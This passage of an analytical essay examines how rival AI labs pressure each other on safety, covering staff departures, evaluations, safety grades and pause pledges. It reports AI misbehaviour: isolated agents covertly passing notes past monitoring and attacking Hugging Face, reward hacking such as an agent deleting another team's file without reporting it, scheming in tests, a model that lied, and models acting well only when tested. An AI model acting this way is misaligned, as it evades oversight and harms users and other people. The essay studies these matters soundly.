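The pressure also worked differently from the way Amodei describes. Coxon condemned both labs he had worked for, so neither could present itself to recruits as the responsible alternative. His posts put pressure on the labs through the press and politicians, and perhaps through investors, since Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. The investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if the company was honest, its filing would have to include the danger Coxon described.

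Amodei's agreement may also have weakened the effect of Coxon's criticism. paddo points out that Amodei endorsed much of it and then published a plan to keep building. By late November, Axios had interviewed more than 20 people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some experts thought companies should stop training new models for now, but both companies had continued to develop more powerful ones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary. A few days later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, which was more than it had offered in September but much less than the pause some people wanted.

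### Should safety-minded staff leave?

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

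A mass departure would be a far stronger sanction than a single one. The labs would lose people they need, including respected safety researchers whose presence reassures customers and officials.

The main objection is that leaving removes a lab's internal critics. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, though they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would resign over a serious breach. If all 100 leave now, none of the remaining 900 will resign over the next breach.

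Insiders also know things outsiders don't. Someone on a safety team can notice a missing test before a model is released, while a former employee may learn of it months later. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was credible because he still led alignment science there. But staying helps only if executives listen, and they are less likely to take threats to resign seriously if nobody ever resigns.

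Bengio's advice also conflicts with Amodei's strategy. If safety-minded researchers left only the careless labs, careful labs would gain staff and the careless ones would have a reason to improve. If they left every frontier lab, no lab could win them over by adopting better practices. Researchers who left could still put pressure on the industry from outside, for example by joining an evaluator or advising a government.

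### Pay, equity and silence

Labs pay researchers partly in shares, so resigning can be very expensive, and an employee who objects to a rushed release may also profit from it. A researcher has to care a great deal about a missing safety test to give up $5 million in shares over it, and most people will find it easier to believe that the test wasn't important. Coxon's sacrifice made him more credible for this reason, but few colleagues are likely to copy it.

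Even people who leave may not be free to explain why. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened the vested equity of those who refused. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after Vox reported it. The signatories of the 2024 letter said confidentiality agreements still prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. They also asked for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. If candidates can't find out why the last person left, a lab that drove that person out is less likely to lose recruits over it.

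A lab can also fire its critics. In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Labs have good reason to punish leaks, since a leaked training method could help a careless competitor. But confidentiality rules can cover warnings about safety as well as trade secrets.

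### The OpenAI firings of October 2026

That difficulty became public on 1 October, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three more members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it independently.

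OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune there had been a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose what each person had done. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the incident. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and added that its work required a high degree of trust.

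The three replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their explanations differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
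- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning and spot bad behaviour. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that senior people supported the work. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

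They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about a harder-to-monitor design for OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that they had no motive for the leak because it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

The two accounts may be less contradictory than they sound. If OpenAI's policies were changing during the investigation, Korbak could have broken a written rule while doing what his colleagues considered normal. Wang accepts that she opened a message she shouldn't have seen, and disputes only how serious that was. But OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the conduct justified dismissal, and the researchers have an interest in presenting it as harmless.

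Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the firings could discourage the people best placed to carry pressure between labs. Balesni couldn't negotiate a common limit with rival companies without telling them something about OpenAI's work, and Korbak couldn't help METR investigate without sharing information. Anyone in a similar job now has to guess how much they may share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how its employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if all the dismissals were justified.

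They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, where Balesni used to work. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement still fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

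## Can rivals see enough to know who is breaking a norm?

Recruits, customers and rival labs can punish a breach only if they know about it. Some of what they know comes from staff who talk to people at other companies, though the firings at OpenAI may have discouraged such conversations. The rest comes from documents the labs publish, outside tests of their models and, more recently, evaluators working inside the labs.

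### How visible is a breach?

Failing to publish a document is the easiest breach to spot. Anyone who looked for Grok 4's system card in July 2025 could see that xAI hadn't published one.

Only experts can spot a weak test, and only if the lab describes it. Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it considers the dangers from its models acceptable. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report about AI automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was poor evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. A researcher at OpenAI could have raised some of these objections from the published summary. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also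 relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that were not public.

Unsafe use of a model inside a company is hidden from almost everyone. Labs often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards switched off, as Gioino (2026) reported in *We can't trust them completely*. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the safety tests that labs publish before a release may not reflect how those labs have used the model internally.

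OpenAI's rivals might never have learned what its agents were doing if the agents had not attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to Gioino, the agents had been passing notes to one another for months, and OpenAI's own monitoring failed to flag their activity. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

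| Breach | Who can see it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Anyone | Grok 4's launch without a system card |
| Weak test | Experts, if the lab describes the test | The survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report |
| Unsafe internal use | Some of the lab's staff, and outsiders if something goes wrong | OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack |

The harder a breach is to detect, the larger the sanction needed to deter it. Peer pressure is therefore strongest against missing paperwork, which rivals can spot more easily but which harms nobody directly. It is weakest against reckless internal use, which is harder to see and can do serious damage.

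### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Rivals can also find weaknesses by testing one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and July 2025 and published their results together that August. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, in simulated situations and with some safeguards disabled. They looked for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong), sabotage, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse.

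Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a seriously misaligned model. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved better than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did worse than comparable Claude models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that the OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

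OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, so Anthropic's tests provided some of the information a card might have included. The tests also suggest that publishing a card can be worthwhile even for a model that isn't its developer's most capable.

How safe a model looked depended partly on the test. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, including o4-mini, resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). Yet o4-mini was also among the models that cooperated more often with misuse. A competitor could make OpenAI look careful or careless by choosing which finding to quote.

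The companies also tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues an aim its users would not approve of. Reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, and the average across all models was below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. The testers deliberately made the scenarios extreme, so these rates don't show how often the models scheme in ordinary use.

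Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is more credible than most of what labs say about their rivals, because it made Anthropic's own product look worse. Both companies also had a reason to be fair, since each was about to publish findings about the other. But such an exchange works only between labs that agree to it, and a lab with something to hide can refuse.

The companies left out unreleased models, most likely because sharing one would show a competitor how far ahead its developer was and what it planned to sell next. As a result, the findings were out of date by the time the companies published them, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 in early August, after the testing finished. Excluding unreleased models also meant that the exercise could reveal nothing about how either lab used its newest models internally.

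### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, regularly publishes grades for AI companies. It wants to make their safety practices easy to compare and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

For the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. They used public documents such as system cards, research papers and test results, and sent each company a survey to fill the gaps. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades on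 the US university scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

The table compares the 2026 scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025). The 2026 scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
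| xAI | D (1.23) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

No company got better than a C− for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the December 2025 edition, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found that xAI's procedures did not link a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. This fits xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, which lied far more often than the company's framework allowed.

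The index makes some weak practices visible to people who would never read a safety framework. A customer can understand a grade of F, and a job applicant can compare two employers in a minute. But there are several objections to the index's method.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and three of those four failed. They may have been marked down for not answering, or they may not have answered because they had little to report. Either way, a company that does careful work in secret will score badly, as it did when Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments.

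Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine an open model more freely. That is partly true, but customers can also remove controls, and Mistral can release weights and still publish a safety framework, as the reviewers asked.

Axios also noted that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. One of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, warned a United Nations conference about AI that same week. A panel with different views might have graded every company more generously, though the ranking could well have been similar. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven reviewers agreed.

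A more basic problem is that reviewers can't grade what nobody outside a company knows. They gave OpenAI its C using evidence gathered up to 3 June, by which time its agents were already passing notes. The grade reflected OpenAI's published policies and tests fairly enough, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of how OpenAI ran its models.

### Gray Swan's tests of cheating

The security company Gray Swan tests how AI models behave. On 1 December 2026, it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results on 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

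Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. It counted an agent as cheating if the agent tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or did something it was not supposed to do. Faisal describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

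| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

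A rival could safely use these figures to say that Grok 4.7 cheats much more than Claude Opus 5.5. The claim that Gemini 4 Neon cheats twice as much as Opus 5.5 would be weaker, because the error range for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Google DeepMind made both the model that cheated most and one that cheated about an eighth as often, so "Google's models cheat" would be a poor summary.

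Labs rank differently depending on which danger is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A lab that scores poorly on one benchmark can usually cite a good score on another.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks. Publishing the data for each model and environment reduces the risk of favouritism, because a developer that did badly can check it for mistakes.

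Even a tester with good access will miss some cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions and flag anything that broke the rules of the task. It warned that the monitor might overlook some cases, so its figures were minimum estimates. Gray Swan's tracker covers models only after their release, so a lab could sell a well-behaved model and still use a more reckless one internally.

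### What evaluators inside a lab can learn

Embedded evaluators are meant to see what these outside tests can't reveal. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR staff access like an employee's, a month after Amodei had committed to it. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators could study that material and publish their conclusions.

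*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that it cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR did much of this work before the new arrangement began. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that, between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people examined data on training, staffing and AI use and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

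METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of the exact figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its best estimate on a combined index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

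Someone watching only Anthropic's public releases could easily have missed the lasting increase in its rate of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models rule that out, but METR needed inside access to get those scores, and no competitor could have bought them.

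METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

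The public statement was true, because 1.97 is less than two, but it understated how close the company was and left out its doubts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this danger. An expert at a rival lab could not have found the discrepancy, because finding it required both versions of the report.

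Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's scrutiny may have mattered. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and may instead have made the statement to avoid being sued for misleading investors about its risks.

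### What the redactions kept from rivals

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

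Anthropic had a good reason for the redactions. If METR had published details of how Anthropic trains its models, OpenAI and Google could have copied them, and an exercise meant to make AI safer would have sped up the race. But the redactions also make METR's reasoning hard to check. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which could have shown whether the acceleration was likely to continue. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

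Rivals mainly need a verdict they can trust, though, and not necessarily the evidence behind it, to decide whether to criticise Anthropic or keep to a shared limit themselves. Nuclear executives rely on INPO's grades in much the same way. METR has also investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI and signed an agreement with the company in November, so it could eventually give Anthropic and OpenAI comparable verdicts on each other.

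For that to work, METR would need similar access at both companies. If one lab let evaluators read its training data and the other allowed only interviews, a clean report on the second would be much weaker evidence. METR would also need to stay independent of companies that can end its access, which is Karpf's main worry about the arrangement. A team of two or three people can examine only a few subjects at a time. METR spent 11 weeks on research acceleration, so it could have missed a serious breach in another part of Anthropic.

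METR's criticism of the August report also gave OpenAI something to quote against Anthropic. A lab with no evaluators would have avoided this embarrassment. Customers and officials could offset the disadvantage of admitting evaluators by treating a refusal to do so as a bad sign.

### Do better scores mean better conduct?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them had answered the latest survey, whereas almost none had been interested at first. But Tegmark is not a neutral judge of his own project, and answering a survey is much easier than changing how a company trains its models. Participation had also stopped growing. Five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine did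 so in July.

A lab that wants a better grade will start with whatever raises it with the least work. Suppose a lab has 100 days of staff time to spend on safety. It could write a whistleblowing policy in ten days or spend all 100 monitoring its internal agents, but reviewers would notice only the policy. The more the grade matters to recruits and customers, the stronger the case for writing the policy first. If the lab takes staff away from monitoring to write it, the grade goes up even though the lab becomes less safe.

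The institute advises each company on how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice involves more than paperwork, such as telling OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before it does so widely. But the institute's comments on Meta show that a good score on a policy may not reflect how the company behaves. Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable scores for quality while Meta was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

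Gray Swan's benchmark is harder to satisfy just by writing a document, because a developer has to change how its model behaves. Gray Swan also keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. A model could still learn to behave well only when it recognises a test, which would raise its score without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The tracker is too new to show whether any developer has responded to it.

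The index has run for longer, and its results suggest that a company can abandon a demanding promise without its grade falling much. The July 2026 reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Their first request to Anthropic was to restore its pledge. Yet Anthropic came top, with a score 0.02 points higher than the year before, because the pledge was only one of many things they weighed.

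## When does rivalry pull safety standards down?

A lab that watches its rivals closely may find it is doing more for safety than it has to. Several labs have weakened their pledges to pause and have also written into their safety frameworks that they might relax a safeguard if a competitor goes without it.

### Marginal-risk clauses

A model's marginal risk is the harm it might add to some baseline, such as a world where people have search engines but no chatbots. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say that measuring risk this way is often sensible. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline, because one careless release then gives every other lab grounds to be less careful.

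By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six used wording that allows or hints at this comparison.

| Company | What would trigger the clause | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards |
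| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Its model is not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security | It may lower its recommended security level |
| Meta (February 2025) | A disaster could happen without "this particular model" | The model does not count as a critical risk |
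| Microsoft (February 2025) | Other tools, including "currently available open-weights models", offer similar help | Microsoft may judge that its model adds little |
| Amazon (February 2025) | The model gives no material help beyond existing research and tools | Amazon may judge that its model adds little |

Anthropic's original 2023 clause was much narrower. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. Anthropic broadened it in October 2024. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had no such clause in their first frameworks, but Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and OpenAI did so in April. Labs can match each other's loopholes as easily as their safeguards, though the dates don't prove that these two copied Anthropic.

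OpenAI attached the most conditions. In a summary of its 2025 framework, it promised to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce any adjustments, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still singled out the clause. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

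The case for these clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, safeguards on a second model of equal ability may not stop anyone, and they take engineers' time and annoy legitimate users. But this argument holds only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions are usually met.

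The argument is weaker for accidents. If one company's chatbot gives bad medical advice, more people are harmed when a second company releases one like it. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

A lab also has to judge its rival's model from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was not sure whether its own model had passed a danger threshold. It would know even less about a competitor's model. A lab eager to launch also has a reason to overrate its rival's abilities and underrate the rival's safeguards.

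### How small steps add up

Suppose five labs release models in turn, and each accepts a chance of catastrophe 0.2 percentage points higher than that of the last model anyone released. Each lab's new model replaces its old one, and the risks are independent.

| Round | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D | Lab E | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
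| Second | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 11.4% |
| Third | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 15.9% |

If every lab had stayed at 1%, the total would have remained at 4.9%. When Lab A launches its second model, it can truthfully say the model is only 0.2 points riskier than Lab E's. But the new model is twice as dangerous as the one it replaces, so the launch adds nearly a full point to the total. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, because each step looks too small to object to.

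OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would prevent this slow rise in risk, but not a sudden one. If all five labs are at 1% and one of them releases a model with a 3% risk, the total risk rises from 4.9% to 6.8%. If the other four then relax their safeguards until their models are at 2.9%, just below the first lab's, the total reaches 13.8%. Most of the increase comes from the four labs that responded to the one that broke the norm.

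OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this. But the first of the four labs to relax its standards would add only about 1.8 points of risk by itself, and it might consider that acceptable if it ignored what the other three were about to do.

Legal liability gives labs some reason not to remove safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and later removed it would struggle to argue in court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

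### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, has one list of safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and another that it recommends for the whole industry. The second list is more demanding and includes security strong enough to withstand most state-backed attempts to steal a model's weights. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

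Anthropic changed how it sets future safeguards, without lowering any already in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic would delay a model capable of dramatically speeding up research:

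- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors at or near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, however carefully the other labs behave. Anthropic could still choose to delay in that case, but it has not promised to.

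The appendix also commits Anthropic to something close to a race to the top. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match with no more effort or expense, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This promise to respond to a rival's example is unusually explicit, and it covers the kind of inexpensive practice that labs already tend to copy.

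If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks of other labs' models, it must publish its comparison with them. If that argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. These requirements make the loophole harder to use quietly. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

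### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since a RAND study had concluded that the highest level of security was "currently not possible".

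In the policy itself, Anthropic also reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened. The expectation that rivals would not wait was enough to prompt the change, even though none had overtaken a lab that had paused.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that everyone at Anthropic knew that declaring a threshold crossed could force a pause and badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short of the threshold, though he thought Anthropic had not made any unreasonable judgements. If the lab that would face a penalty also decides whether it is due, a severe penalty can undermine itself, because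 raising *s* in the deterrence condition lowers *p*.

Karnofsky also answered the charge that Anthropic was starting a race to the bottom. He did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He expected a company that cared little about risk to drop its promise as soon as it became burdensome, and he thought it better to admit this early than to abandon the promise in a crisis. He also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

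Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, since many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They also thought the old promise had some value, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. On balance, though, they came to view the revision more favourably.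 They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they valued the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently voiced similar doubts about slowing down without regulation, according to Semafor. But Anthropic had done more than any other lab to promote leading by example. It concluded that rivals had copied its framework within months, but that the world had not reached the agreement needed to support the more expensive safeguards. The record of matching similarly shows labs quickly copying documents but never a delay.

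### An offer to slow down if others do

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, four months after the revision. The company said it would expect to slow down or temporarily stop, provided its closest competitors verifiably did the same. It argued that one lab pausing alone "accomplishes much less", because this changes who is in front without creating any wider process for deciding what to do next.

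A coordinated pause would be hard to arrange. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic noted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

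Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic's offer requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals act, and its wording, "expect", is weaker than "promise". If every lab made the same offer, each could wait indefinitely for another to go first.

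A conditional offer to pause can still be useful, because a lab that fears being left behind learns that at least one competitor says it would join, so proposing a pause is less risky. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Whether labs could lawfully agree on a pause is uncertain. Anthropic has also slowed down without waiting for its rivals, as with the training delay it announced on 30 November.

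### Why more labs can mean more speed

Karnofsky and Anthropic both assume that a cautious lab risks falling behind its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, build that assumption into an economic model. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down, so it is less likely to finish first. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

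The main result is that the race gets riskier as the number of firms grows, with each firm putting a larger share of its resources into speed. An example much simpler than the paper's model shows why.

In a simple model, two firms each choose what share of their resources to put into speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share divided by the sum of both shares, and the chance of a catastrophe is the average of the two. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but if there is a catastrophe, both get nothing. If both firms put 20% into speed, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one raises its share to 50%, its chance of winning rises to 71% and the chance of a catastrophe to 35%, so it can expect 0.71 × 0.65 = 0.46. But if both put in 50%, each can expect only 0.25, and neither can do better by changing its share alone.

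With *n* firms, the share at which nobody gains by changing is

(*n* − 1)/*n*.

The figure is 50% for two firms, 67% for three and 80% for five. A firm that speeds up gets the full increase in its own chance of winning but shares the extra danger with all the other firms.

The paper also finds a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms can then put more into safety as well as speed. Above it, more resources make a catastrophe more likely.

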